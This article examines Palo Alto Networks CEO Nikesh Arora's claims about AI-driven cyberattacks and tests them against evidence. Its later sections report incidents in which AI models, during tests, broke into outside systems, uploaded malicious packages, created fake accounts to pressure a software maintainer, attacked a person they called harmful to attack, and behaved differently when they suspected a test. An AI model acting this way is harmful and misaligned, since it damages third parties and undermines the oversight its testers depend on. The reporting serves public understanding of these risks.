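# Nikesh Arora on AI, cyber risk and policy at Davos and other forums

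## Who is Nikesh Arora, and where does he speak about AI risk?

Nikesh Arora is a technology executive who grew up in India and has been chairman and chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, one of the world's largest cybersecurity companies, since June 2018. He often speaks about artificial intelligence and cybersecurity at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, at AI summits, on business television and podcasts, and to investors. He talks mainly about how AI changes cyberattacks, what companies should do about it, and what governments can and cannot do. His company sells the defences he recommends, so his claims need checking against evidence from people who don't sell them.

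He came to the job from telecoms and internet advertising. According to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Nikesh Arora*, he studied electrical engineering at Banaras Hindu University and earned master's degrees in business administration and finance in the United States. He founded T-Motion, which merged with T-Mobile International in 2002, and served as T-Mobile's chief marketing officer. He then spent ten years at Google, where he ran the business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, then global sales, and rose to chief business officer. He left to become president and chief operating officer of SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor. The host of a Fortune podcast (2024) said that Arora's father was in the Air Force and the family moved around a lot.

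None of those jobs was in security. In CRN's *Palo Alto Networks CEO Nikesh Arora*, Lee Waskevich, who heads security at ePlus Technology, which works with Palo Alto Networks, saw this as an advantage because Arora, as an outsider, felt free to try things that others in the industry would not. After eight years, Arora is no longer an outsider. But he is still a business executive rather than a security researcher, and when he talks about what an AI model can do, he is mostly passing on what his engineers found.

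The Israeli entrepreneur Nir Zuk cofounded Palo Alto Networks in 2005 to sell firewalls, which inspect the traffic between a network and the outside world and block whatever breaks the rules. Under Arora, the company has bought one firm after another to sell nearly everything else a security department needs, including software that watches for intruders and scripts that repair a flaw automatically. The stock market valued the company at about $18 billion when he arrived. Its value had reached $127 billion by November 2024, according to *Silicon Valley veteran Nikesh Arora on tech's role in government* (Albergotti, 2024), and $300 billion by September 2026, according to *Palo Alto Networks' Nikesh Arora is building a defense* (Garfinkle, 2026), a Fortune profile. The company has more than 70,000 customers, including hospitals and banks.

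Garfinkle's profile presents Arora as the person other chief executives call when AI frightens them. Arora told her that before 2026, a call to a company about cybersecurity might as well have been answered with "Sure, stand right by the insurance guy." Chief executives became eager to talk after the arrival of Mythos, a line of Anthropic AI models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Arora's staff tried the models on the company's systems in April 2026. The account of this new demand is Arora's own, and the profile's warmest endorsement ("Nikesh's voice rises above all others") comes from Lee Klarich, his chief product and technology officer.

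Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is a better witness. He has turned to Arora for years, since well before Mythos, and his stated reason has little to do with security. "I think it's hard to get direct, actionable advice," he told Garfinkle (2026) in *Why Sam Altman takes his hardest questions to Nikesh Arora*, adding that most people are unsure, busy or afraid to offend. Arora has been known for bluntness since his time at Google, where he reportedly drove colleagues to tears, and he doesn't deny it. Altman also doubts that anyone can patch every bug on the internet and wants "a new model of cybersecurity". He isn't neutral either, since the leading AI companies want to sell their own models as cyber defences and so compete with Arora.

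### Attacks and defences in plain words

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw to break in. A researcher may know that a program mishandles certain input long before anybody works out how to use it to take control of the machine. When the maker learns of a flaw, it can issue a patch, a corrected piece of code, which protects only the customers who install it. Many attacks need no software flaw. In phishing, for example, the attacker sends a message that tricks somebody into typing a password into a fake site.

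At a summit held by the news outlet Axios on 4 December 2025, Arora urged companies to invest in detection and remediation, which means noticing intrusions and repairing the damage. Firewalls, passwords and patches, by contrast, are meant to keep intruders out. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks CEO says AI demands a new focus* (2025) reported his reasoning that attackers "have to be right once", while defenders have to be right every time. The arithmetic partly supports him. If a defence stops 99 attempts in 100, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But this calculation counts any entry as a defeat, and a company can still catch an intruder while he looks for something worth stealing.

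Security teams track the interval as mean time to detect, the average time between the start of an intrusion and its discovery. This average can mislead. If a company discovers one intrusion after an hour, another after five hours and a third after thirty days, its mean is about ten days, which is far from all three. The average also excludes intrusions that nobody discovers.

Detection depends on knowing what normal activity looks like. In his interview with Albergotti, Arora gave the example of an employee who logs in one morning and tries to download five terabytes of data to a personal server. He also described the attack on SolarWinds, in which state hackers corrupted the supplier's network-management software (Arora called it hardware) to reach its customers. His company knew from its monitoring that the product never contacted the outside world, and blocked the product's first attempt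 to do so. SolarWinds replied that nothing was wrong on its side, and only a third party's investigation found the break-in. This is a company's account of its own success, but it explains the method. Arora acknowledged that the method can fail in two ways: it can mistake an attack for normal activity (a false negative), which results in a breach, or mistake normal activity for an attack (a false positive), which stops a customer's legitimate business.

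A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using accounts, as well as producing text. Arora likes to say that agents give AI "arms and legs", a phrase that also appears in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Palo Alto Networks's Nikesh Arora*. He gave Albergotti the example of an agent that books a flight, a car and a dinner table. The security problem is that each of those services must then check the agent's identity and authorization, or in his words, "Who are you and who allowed you to talk to me?"

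### What he said at Davos

The Forum brings politicians and executives to Davos every January. Arora's published comments from there all date from one week in 2023, and only one sentence is about AI.

On 18 January that year the Forum launched its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2023*, a report written with the consultancy Accenture and based on surveys, workshops and interviews with over 300 experts and executives. The World Economic Forum's press release, *Geopolitical Instability Raises Threat of 'Catastrophic Cyberattack in Next Two Years'* (2023), included a statement from Arora on investment. He said that attackers "double down" in hard economic times and that there was "no path to success that is not heavily driven by AI and automation". He argued that companies moving their business online should rethink their security architecture now and invest in "intelligent platforms". He also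 said boards and top managers should build security into everything from operations to innovation, because only then would their companies have resilience that helped the business instead of holding it back.

ChatGPT had been out for seven weeks. Nobody else in the release mentioned AI, so Arora was early in a sense, but he meant AI as a tool for defenders and did not mention attackers using it. He offered no evidence for his sweeping claim, and "intelligent platforms" fairly describes the products his own company sells.

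The Forum also named him on the panel for that morning's half-hour press conference, with Jeremy Jurgens of the Forum, Julie Sweet of Accenture, Jürgen Stock of Interpol and Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania. Infosecurity Magazine's report on the event, *Geopolitical Instability Means a Cyber "Catastrophe" is Imminent*, quoted the other four but not Arora.

Arora also spoke to Business Today TV, an Indian channel, on the sidelines of the meeting, as Singal (2023) reports in *'Cyber threats will continue to grow,' says Palo Alto Networks CEO*. He mainly argued that people had been connecting everything to the internet for some thirty years, that each connection gave "bad actors" another way in, and that the threat would keep growing as long as people kept connecting things. He advised ordinary users to practise "good hygiene". They should share little personal data, because a thief who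 has someone's date of birth and Aadhaar card (India's national identity document) can open an account in that person's name. He also advised them to put a double lock on anything valuable, such as bank accounts and email, and to avoid falling for phishing.

He praised India's banks for confirming transactions with one-time passwords, and for tokenisation, which means businesses don't have to store customers' financial data. He said both follow the principle of zero trust, under which a system checks a user's identity every time instead of trusting anyone already inside. This is sound, standard advice, although a phisher can ask for a one-time code as easily as a password. Singal does not mention AI in the article.

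Arora also repeated a statistic that he had heard from Rama at one of the week's panels and found startling: if cybercrime were a country, it would have the third-largest GDP in the world, after the United States and China. Rama got it from a 2020 report by the firm Cybersecurity Ventures, which forecast that cybercrime would cause $10.5 trillion in damage in 2025, up from $3 trillion in 2015. That damage includes things like lost productivity, whereas GDP measures what a country produces, so the comparison shows little more than that the problem is big.

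Arora gave at least two more interviews at the same Davos meeting. Cyber Tzar's *Nikesh Arora Of Palo Alto Networks Talks About Need For Cyber Security* (2023) lists one with the Indian channel CNBC-TV18, and a video catalogue entry, *nikesh arora emphasises the need to tighten cyber security*, lists another, on security risks and Indian start-ups. Neither listing quotes him. The same catalogue gives the length of the Business Today conversation as over nineteen minutes, so Singal's short article must leave out a good deal.

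There is almost no record of Arora speaking about AI risk at Davos or other forums after 2023. According to a photo caption published by NBC New York, he appeared on CNBC's *Squawk Box* at Davos on 16 January 2024, but the accompanying article is about a later interview on his company's share price.

Arora is not listed as a speaker on the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity panels, where one would expect to find him. The Forum's video page for the 2023 session *Protecting Cyberspace amid Exponential Change* lists no speakers, so it is not evidence that he took part. The published speakers of "Cutting through Cyber Complexity" (2025) and "Hard Realities of Cyber Threats" (2026) do not include him. dig.watch's *Cyber Defenders in the Age of AI* (2026) records the panel whose title sounds closest to his subject, held on 21 January 2026. Its speakers were Jessica Rosenworcel, a former chair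 of the US communications regulator, Marc Murtra of Telefónica, and the heads of two rival security companies, Nadav Zafrir of Check Point and Jill Popelka of Darktrace. Arora may well have been in Davos, where much of the week's activity takes place in private meetings and at companies' own events that leave no public record.

### The other forums

His views on AI risk, then, come overwhelmingly from other places, and what he says there depends a good deal on who is asking.

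CNBC has interviewed Arora since June 2018, the month he took over, when he and his predecessor appeared on *Mad Money*, Jim Cramer's stock-market programme. They discussed platforms, cloud software and machine learning, according to Palo Alto Networks' *CEO Nikesh Arora and Vice Chairman Mark McLaughlin on Mad Money* (2018). In February 2024 Cramer, whose charitable trust owned the stock, as NBC New York disclosed, asked him why the shares had just fallen by more than 20% after the company cut its forecast. "There is no cybersecurity abyss," Arora replied. The company wanted to "platformize" its customers, which means persuading them to replace many separate security products with one integrated set from Palo Alto Networks. He returned after the fiscal fourth-quarter results of 2026 and said that companies must overhaul about $1 trillion of ageing security systems, according to OODA Loop's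 summary, *Palo Alto CEO says $1 trillion of cybersecurity infrastructure isn't ready*. Bloomberg also interviews him. Such programmes are ultimately about whether to own the shares, and AI comes up as a reason for customers to spend.

On earnings calls with financial analysts, AI risk can mean the risk that AI makes the company's products unnecessary. By early 2026, that fear had pushed down the shares of many software firms. Arora answered that language models were not accurate enough to replace security products any time soon, CRN's *Palo Alto Networks CEO* reported. He also told the analysts he was "still confused" about why investors saw a threat, according to Channel Dive.

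Within weeks of that call, he spoke in New Delhi at the India AI Impact Summit, whose audience included policymakers. He warned there that technology was moving faster than institutions, according to Republic World's *Trust, Governance, & Security Are Key Challenges In AI Era* (2026). Lokmat Times' *Palo Alto Networks CEO warns AI 'Gold Rush' risks trust, security crisis* (2026) reports that on 19 February he called AI a "gold rush" and said companies that put speed ahead of testing and safeguards risked a crisis of trust and security. His views on the call and at the summit are compatible, because AI may endanger his customers while leaving his products in demand. But someone who heard only the earnings call would have a very different idea of how worried he is from someone who heard only the summit speech.

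In September 2026, around the HumanX conference in Amsterdam, CNBC asked Arora about the proposal from several AI company leaders to limit how fast their models improve. He thought it was unrealistic (Constantin, 2026, *'Not everybody is going to pace themselves'*). On 24 November he paid a courtesy call on Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, and afterwards praised Modi's grasp of technology and eye for its "optimistic side" rather than assessing its risks (IANS, 2026, *Tech leader Nikesh Arora meets PM Modi, praises his 'grasp of technology'*).

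Arora says the most about AI risk in long interviews. In November 2024, Albergotti asked him whether AI might one day become too dangerous to make widely available, a question financial analysts have little reason to ask. Arora gave a long answer about who controls such a system. On the podcast 20VC in 2026, he discussed the weakness of AI guardrails, Mythos and whether governments should intervene, according to the list of topics published by Gondola.

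Arora's friendliest venues are his own company's. Palo Alto Networks holds customer conferences called Ignite and launches products by livestream. Arora and Klarich were both on the bill for one such launch on 29 April 2025, Palo Alto Networks' *Hello Tomorrow* (2025). The company also produces a podcast, *Threat Vector*, and Arora was the guest on its hundredth episode, Palo Alto Networks' *Securing AI Without Slowing Business* (2026). Trade shows are almost as friendly. In Futurum Group's *Palo Alto Networks on their Strategies for AI Security*, from the 2025 RSAC security conference, the analyst Daniel Newman asked Arora which of that morning's four product releases excited him most. Arora began his answer with "the risk companies have", meaning the risk of resting on their laurels until the next wave of technology brings four new competitors.

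## How does he say AI changes cyberattacks, and does the evidence agree?

Arora argues that AI takes away the time defenders used to have. In his account, a capable model finds vulnerabilities faster than people can, combines several small ones into a working attack, and carries it out with little human help. Doing this by hand took people days or months, which gave companies time to install a patch or notice the intruder.

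Arora was making part of this case well before Mythos. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, recorded soon after the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 appeared in early 2025, he said that people could already use freely available models without guardrails to get suggestions for exploiting a known flaw, and get another if the first one failed. The host asked whether AI was helping attackers more than defenders for the moment. Arora joked that he could always "sell our book", then conceded that it might be, since many companies had not installed the newest defences. On 30 March 2026, eight days before his company started testing Mythos, he published an op-ed called "Weaponized Intelligence". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palo Alto's CEO Said 'AI Must Fight AI'* (2026) summarised its argument that AI puts sophisticated attacks within reach of many more people.

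Arora gave the fullest version of his argument to financial analysts on 2 June, in Palo Alto Networks' *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). He said models like Mythos can find a vulnerability and turn it into a weapon in minutes, where people had needed months, and can already run an attack campaign from start to finish. About a minute later, he said campaigns "without human intervention" were a few years away. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and the second fits his company's evidence better. *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Sherrod DeGrippo, a vice president at Unit 42, the company's threat intelligence team, who said in August that attackers were using AI at every stage of an attack, but "piece by piece by piece". Yet Axios had described an attack that Anthropic uncovered in November 2025 as "fully automated". People in the field evidently disagree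 about how much human help an attack can have and still count as automated.

### How much does speed matter?

According to the notes for the January 2026 episode of the *Threat Vector* podcast, Palo Alto Networks cut its own mean time to detect from four days to one minute by redesigning its systems.

Suppose an intruder needs five hours to get in, find something worth stealing and copy it. A company that takes four days, or 96 hours, to notice finds out 91 hours after the intruder has finished, while one that notices after a minute has almost five hours to stop the theft.

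The slower company, which takes four days to detect an attack, might have coped with a slower attacker. In August 2026, Unit 42 was investigating a case in which somebody used a system of AI agents against one of its customers, exploiting 50 applications and other weaknesses in under ten hours. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, estimated that the same attack would have taken at least ten days before AI, Kapko reports. Detection after four days would leave at least six days to stop a ten-day attack, but would come about 86 hours after a ten-hour attack had finished. Arora's argument depends on attacks taking less time than most companies need to notice them, which he says is still days.

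He also told the analysts that Unit 42 had simulated a ransomware attack, from entry to the theft of data, in 25 minutes. If defenders detected such an attack within one minute, they would have 24 minutes to respond. He said most customers of XSIAM, his company's monitoring product, now respond to threats in under ten minutes, which would be fast enough.

Every figure here comes from Palo Alto Networks. The ten days are one executive's estimate for an attack that never took place, and Unit 42 chose the conditions of its own simulation. The one-minute figure comes from a podcast's publicity, which gives no count of intrusions and no definition of detection. A monitoring system that raises alarms about nearly everything can easily raise one within a minute, but then somebody has to spend hours finding the real one. A security company running its own products with its own experts should also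 do better than a hospital. The general point still holds, because an attack that takes hours will finish before a company that needs days can stop it. But it is much less clear how many attacks now take hours, and one investigated case is not enough to tell.

### What did the Mythos test find?

Palo Alto Networks was one of the first companies in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected firms access to Mythos so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. According to Garfinkle, the April test used an unreleased version of the model on the company's internal infrastructure, and the results convinced Arora that cybersecurity had changed permanently.

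Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) gives a more detailed and slightly different account. It reports that testing began on 7 April and that staff scanned the code of more than 130 products. The scan therefore mostly covered software the company sells, rather than the network it runs on. Staff also used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the results can't all be attributed to Mythos.

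By 13 May, Palo Alto Networks had 75 confirmed flaws, none of which attackers were known to be using. The company grouped them into 26 entries for the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, where it normally adds fewer than five a month. In Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026), product chief Lee Klarich said that in several cases the models combined flaws that might not have deserved disclosure individually into a high-severity problem, which earlier AI systems had struggled to do. The models also wrote working exploits more than 70% of the time in internal tests. These results directly support the first two steps of Arora's account, finding flaws and joining them together.

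However, Klarich said his staff spent a "tremendous amount of time" building software to connect the models to the code and give them background information. An outside attacker would normally have neither the source code nor that information. About 30% of the reported flaws were not real, though the rate varied widely depending on how researchers set up the models.

Arora told the analysts in June that the error rate often reached 25%, which means that one in four reported flaws isn't real. If a company lets AI act on its own findings, he said, it may try to patch something that works and break something else. He gave this as a reason customers still need security companies. But it also suggests that the same model is more useful to an attacker than to a defender. An attacker who tries a flaw that isn't there usually loses only a few minutes, although repeated failures may reveal the attack.

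A critic at flyingpenguin, a security blog, compared the announcement with Palo Alto Networks' own list of advisories and found 23 catalogue entries for that day instead of 26. The critic allowed that the missing ones may have been waiting for another company's disclosure. None of the flaws was rated critical and only three were rated high. The critic also said they were familiar kinds of flaws that commercial code scanners have been finding for twenty years. That last objection is weaker than it looks, because even a security company like Palo Alto Networks had evidently not found these flaws with older tools.

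The critic's best point concerns a critical vulnerability in the company's firewalls that is not among the 26 flaws. Hackers whom Unit 42 believes to be state-backed first tried to exploit it on 9 April, two days after the AI testing began, and succeeded about a week later. The company disclosed it on 5 May and has not credited AI with finding it. The first scan may not have reached that code in time. Still, an attack revealed the most dangerous flaw of those weeks, while the models were finding less serious ones.

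Accounts differ on how much faster the models were than people. On the earnings call, Arora said that the company did a year's worth of penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system with its owner's permission, in under three weeks. A year's work in three weeks is about 17 times as fast. Gondola's listing for his later interview on the podcast 20VC includes a chapter titled "Finding in 6 Weeks What Would Take 6 Years", which would be 52 times as fast, though that is the programme's wording. 20VC's *Nikesh Arora on the Frontier Model Problem* (2026) dates the episode to 22 June, less than three weeks after the call.

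The published counts fit the smaller claim better. The company usually finds and discloses five to ten flaws a month, according to Axios, so the 75 it found in about five weeks would normally take 7.5 to 15 months. Six years' worth would be 360 to 720 flaws. Even the smaller speed-up probably overstates the models' lasting effect, because a first scan with a new tool picks up flaws that have been in the code for years. The second and third scans will be a better measure of that effect, since they have to find flaws the first one missed.

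The test also led the company to make forecasts, which have changed over time. In its April guide, Palo Alto Networks (2026) expected models with deep cybersecurity abilities to be commonplace within six months. In May it said organisations had three to five months before AI-driven exploits started to become normal. By August, Kapko reports, Unit 42 was describing its April estimate as "within a year" and said that the early waves had come after five months. The company has published no method for any of these forecasts. One ten-hour attack is a good reason to take the forecast seriously, but it is far from showing that such attacks are commonplace.

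The company wrote in its May guide that the models so far "only find new attacks, not new attack techniques". They find new vulnerabilities but exploit them in ways defenders already know, and early tests suggested that the company's existing products stopped most such attacks. Arora has since told CNBC that nothing installed seven or ten years ago is ready for AI at "machine speed", according to OODA Loop. Both can be true, because an old system may recognise an attack and still react too slowly, but the guide makes the threat sound more manageable than he does.

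### AI with arms and legs

The second threat in Arora's account comes from AI that companies install themselves. In a 2025 interview with Jim Cramer, reported in NBC Chicago's *Palo Alto Networks CEO describes cybersecurity risk with agentic AI*, he used Waymo, the driverless taxi service, to explain what he meant by giving AI "arms and legs". Passengers let the AI decide where to turn, when to stop and how fast to go. Someone reading a chatbot's wrong answer may notice the mistake before acting on it, but a driverless car acts without that check. Arora expected people to supervise such systems less and less, and said companies must therefore protect the points where outsiders could access them, especially once agents manage critical infrastructure.

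On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Arora gave more modest examples. He said some companies had let chatbots act too soon, and the chatbots had given away cars and refunded airline tickets. Customers most feared, he said, that a model would give the wrong answer, that it would run amok or take control, or that somebody would hijack it.

Whoever hijacks an agent can use its accounts and permissions, much as if he had bribed an employee. An agent can also go wrong by itself, like an employee who is careless or worse. In both cases the agent is already inside the network with permission to be there, so a firewall at the edge may have nothing to block, and monitoring can miss the agent because its activity may look normal. Arora told the analysts in June that every agent is a new identity for a company to manage, and that these identities are "the primary attack vector of the future". His company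 had recently bought CyberArk, which sells identity security, and had launched a product to manage agents' identities the month before.

Arora's Waymo comparison also shows how expensive it is to make an agent trustworthy. According to 许, in *一线厂商：超过一半的企业现在用AI的方法是错的*, a Chinese translation of the 20VC conversation, Arora called Waymo the biggest agent product in existence and guessed that training it for rare situations had cost tens of billions of dollars. He said nobody could put a general-purpose model into a Mercedes and tell it to drive home. Most companies that give an agent access to their accounts or customer records will spend far less preparing it.

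But a company's agent may face deliberate attacks, whereas a driverless car mainly has to cope with accidents. Sonya Huang, one of the Sequoia hosts, raised a related objection. She said people once worried that doctored images on the road would turn driverless cars into weapons, but the danger had stayed academic. She asked which fears about language models would turn out the same. Arora replied that attackers were already using models to work faster, and that someone malicious might one day get hold of a very capable model and use it to design a virus. He gave no example of an attacker taking over a company's agent.

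### What the incidents of 2026 add

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, described months of preparation, sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that hijacking the tool was the only new step and that the others needed no AI.

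If Segal is right, the theft strongly supports Arora's warning about agents as targets but offers very little support for his argument about speed, because the hackers took months. A company can cut its detection time to one minute and still miss a sham job interview, because no alarm on its network covers it. The theft also shows that one of the year's most expensive attacks could succeed mostly through old-fashioned deception.

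The best evidence that models can attack real systems with little human help comes from accidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did.

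Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and such disclosures also advertise what the product can do. But Meta confirmed a similar break-in by one of its models, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), so the evidence for this ability doesn't come only from Anthropic. These incidents support the third step of Arora's account, that a model can carry out an attack with little human help. They don't show that criminals can do the same at will, or how long an attack takes. They only loosely fit his picture of agents as insiders, because nobody hijacked these models, and their testers had asked them to attack something but lost control of which systems they attacked.

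A separate incident occurred in July during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. It had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards for the test, so the incident is poor evidence of what an ordinary customer's agent would do.

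The institute's researchers then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This supports what Arora told Sequoia's hosts, that a company that lets a model act must put its own controls around it, whatever guardrails the model comes with. Newer Claude models attacked less in the same scenario, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave when they don't think they are being tested.

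## What does he tell companies and boards to do, and how far does his business shape the advice?

Arora tells companies to assume that intruders will get in, to detect them within minutes, and to replace any system too old or too scattered to help. He also wants companies to limit what their AI agents can do before deploying them. Palo Alto Networks sells something for each of these recommendations, though a company could follow some of them without buying anything.

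### Detection first, then patching

"Don't spend all your money in protection," Arora told the Axios summit in December 2025. He said AI would be very useful for detection and remediation.

His asymmetry argument, that attackers need to succeed only once, applies to getting in. Once inside, an intruder has to take several steps unnoticed and the defender needs to notice only one, so the odds partly reverse. If a theft takes six steps, such as stealing an administrator's password and copying a database, and monitoring has an independent 30% chance of catching each one, the chance that all six go unnoticed is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. In practice, an intruder who can hide one step can often hide the next, and catching him at the sixth may be too late, but even mediocre detection can be worth paying for.

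The advice is also less self-serving than it looks, because customers who moved money from protection to monitoring, as Arora suggested, would be taking it from his biggest business. Network and AI security, which is largely protection, brought in $8.35 billion of the company's $11.5 billion revenue in the fiscal year that ended in July 2026, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Cortex, the division that includes its monitoring products, brought in $1.92 billion. But the company expects Cortex to grow by about 30% in the next fiscal year, and network security by a little over 10%, so Arora was also steering customers towards the faster-growing division.

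By November 2026 he was putting much more weight on finding and fixing flaws before attackers do. In the earnings call of 18 November, transcribed by Forecaster (2026), he said almost every company was testing its own systems with AI, and that the need for this would last another 12 to 18 months. He told companies to keep installing patches, use "virtual patches" to protect whatever they can't patch yet, and modernise their old systems so that they can detect and repair an attack in record time. He called modernisation the most important of the three because there is "no silver bullet" for preventing an attack.

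The first two are protection. This is consistent with his advice a year earlier, when he told companies not to spend all their money on protection, because he didn't tell them to spend nothing on it. Closing most openings makes it harder for an attacker to find one, and models like Mythos have greatly reduced the effort of searching. The asymmetry argument, however, applies to patching as much as to firewalls. It is a good reason to have some detection, but it doesn't show how a company should divide its budget.

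### Virtual patches and the 2,000 companies

A virtual patch is a rule in a firewall or similar device that blocks attempts to exploit a particular flaw without changing the faulty software behind it. This gives the customer time to test the real patch. On the November call, Arora said researchers were discovering critical and severe flaws at nearly seven times last year's monthly average, and that hurried patching had partly caused several recent outages at large companies and governments. Alspach (2026) notes in *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks' $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* that Arora did not specify which outages. The claim is plausible, but it is also a sales argument for virtual patches.

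The case for blocking rules is strongest for industrial equipment. In September, Arora asked analysts to imagine patching an oil rig at sea that nobody can reach remotely. He said it takes 55 days to patch such systems or open-source software, whereas his company can write and distribute a blocking rule in under four hours. The two figures measure different things, because a blocking rule leaves the flaw in place. A firewall rule also can't stop an attack that doesn't pass through the firewall.

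Palo Alto Networks (2026) built the Frontier AI Critical Defense Program around this method and announced it on 19 August. Industrial equipment makers, health-care organisations, software companies and open-source projects work with the company on virtual patches for critical infrastructure. The partners include Anthropic, OpenAI, Mitsubishi Electric and Health-ISAC, a group through which health-care organisations share warnings. The company said it had recently used frontier models to find more than 14,000 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Each flaw needs a patch, so the company is adding to the backlog that its service is meant to relieve, although it would be worse if attackers found the flaws first.

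According to Futurum's *Can Frontier Virtual Patching Close the AI Exposure Gap?*, Trend Micro, Fortinet and Broadcom have sold virtual patching for years, and the real change is the source of the flaws. Palo Alto Networks can write rules for flaws that it or its partners have found but not yet made public. Such rules are useful because, according to Futurum, attackers have a working exploit for 29% of catalogued vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure.

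On 1 September Arora said his company had discussed the programme with roughly 2,000 companies, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *万亿美元旧设施面临淘汰！Palo Alto(PANW.US)CEO放豪言* (2026). The programme was then 13 days old, so this would mean about 150 companies a day. He was probably including an older service with a similar name, Frontier AI Defense, which tests customers' own systems and had launched by mid-May, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Frontier* (2026). 赵's *CEO称万亿"安全债"亟待偿还，Palo Alto业绩超预期*, which covers the same remarks, describes the August programme as testing customers' defences, which sounds like the older service. In June, Arora had already counted 1,200 customer interactions since Mythos and 800 completed meetings, according to CEO Interviews. The 2,000 conversations are evidence of interest, but he did not say how many companies had signed up.

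### A trillion dollars of old systems

Arora wants companies to replace their old security systems, and on 1 September he estimated the size of the job for analysts: "There is approximately $1 trillion of global cybersecurity debt." The metaphor comes from software engineering, where "technical debt" means work put off until later, usually at greater cost.

He gave no calculation, and no analyst asked for one on the September or November call. It is unclear whether the trillion is what customers originally paid for the old systems, what new ones would cost, or the losses they risk by waiting. In September he applied the figure to cybersecurity. By November it was "north of $1 trillion of legacy security and IT infrastructure", which should be a much larger category, but the number had barely changed.

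The company's other figures provide a rough check on the $1 trillion. Arora said in September that five years was too long for such a replacement and that customers typically settle on one to three. Replacing $1 trillion of systems in three years would cost about $333 billion a year. On the same call Dipak Golechha, the chief financial officer, put the company's entire potential market at $340 billion by 2030. If that estimate is per year, as is normal, replacing old systems would take up nearly all of it. So either the trillion includes a great deal that Palo Alto Networks doesn't sell, or the work will take much longer than Arora wants.

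Without a calculation, the figure shows only that he thinks the problem is huge. A board can't use it to work out its own company's share. Age alone is also a poor guide, because some old systems work better than some new ones. A company would learn more by listing its own systems and testing which ones fail to detect attacks in time.

### One vendor for everything

His most commercial recommendation is to put security data and tools on one company's platform. "Platformization is the only solution for real-time defense," he told the analysts in September. The argument is that separate products can miss an attack that moves between systems. If an intruder steals a password on a laptop, uses it to enter a cloud account and copies a database from there, three products might each record one slightly odd event, and nobody would connect them. Palo Alto Networks' *When Security Becomes an Afterthought*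 (2026) cites a Unit 42 finding that 70% of incidents now involve at least three such areas. Arora added that AI can't work well on data kept in separate systems.

This is a strong argument for putting the data together but a weaker one for using a single vendor, since a company can also collect records from several vendors' products in one place, though it then has to make them compatible. Arora's main evidence is the fast response times of XSIAM customers. He cites no comparison with similar companies that spent as much on several good products, which would be needed to know whether using a single vendor made the difference. He also said that customers who adopt the platform go on to spend over 20% more with his company each year, which benefits shareholders but is little evidence of better security.

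Arora himself has described the main risk of relying on one supplier. Awesome Capital's *Palo Alto Networks launches AI-driven security offerings to tackle cyberattacks* (2025) reports his comments in October 2025, after a breach at F5, a maker of networking equipment. He said that an attack on a supplier's back-end systems can expose thousands of customers by revealing flaws in the code they share. The same risk must apply to Palo Alto Networks, whose firewalls contained the critical flaw that hackers exploited in April 2026. A supplier can also harm its customers by accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, one of Palo Alto Networks' main rivals, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

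Some companies buy firewalls from two makers so that a flaw in one doesn't expose every office. Golechha said in November that customers were dropping the second maker because one is easier to patch. That may be right for customers who were neglecting both sets of firewalls, but a company that patches well would be giving up a safeguard for convenience.

Arora's explanation of his acquisitions raises another objection. He told analysts that 40 or 50 start-ups may be working on a new problem, and that his company buys one when it realises that "some other company had the strategy right". So the best answer to a new threat often comes from another company first, and a customer who buys only from Palo Alto Networks has to wait for it to notice. Arora accepted in September that customers would use start-ups' niche products in the meantime, a more flexible position than "the only solution".

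### Controlling AI agents, and thinking about security early

Arora advises companies to treat each AI agent as a user with its own identity, give it only the permissions its job needs, and be able to withdraw them at once. He told analysts in September that many companies run agents without any formal oversight. His example was an agent at an AI lab that had escaped its test environment that summer, which he blamed on the lab's failure to restrict the agent's access. In November he said companies should start with coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, because they already use them and mostly haven't worked out how to secure them.

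Security people have long given the same advice about human employees, and it doesn't depend on his products. But by November, an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, had convinced him that no fixed set of rules can anticipate everything an agent might try. He wants a second AI model to watch the agent, and he thinks the same people must train both: "I don't know how it's supposed to behave because I didn't train it."

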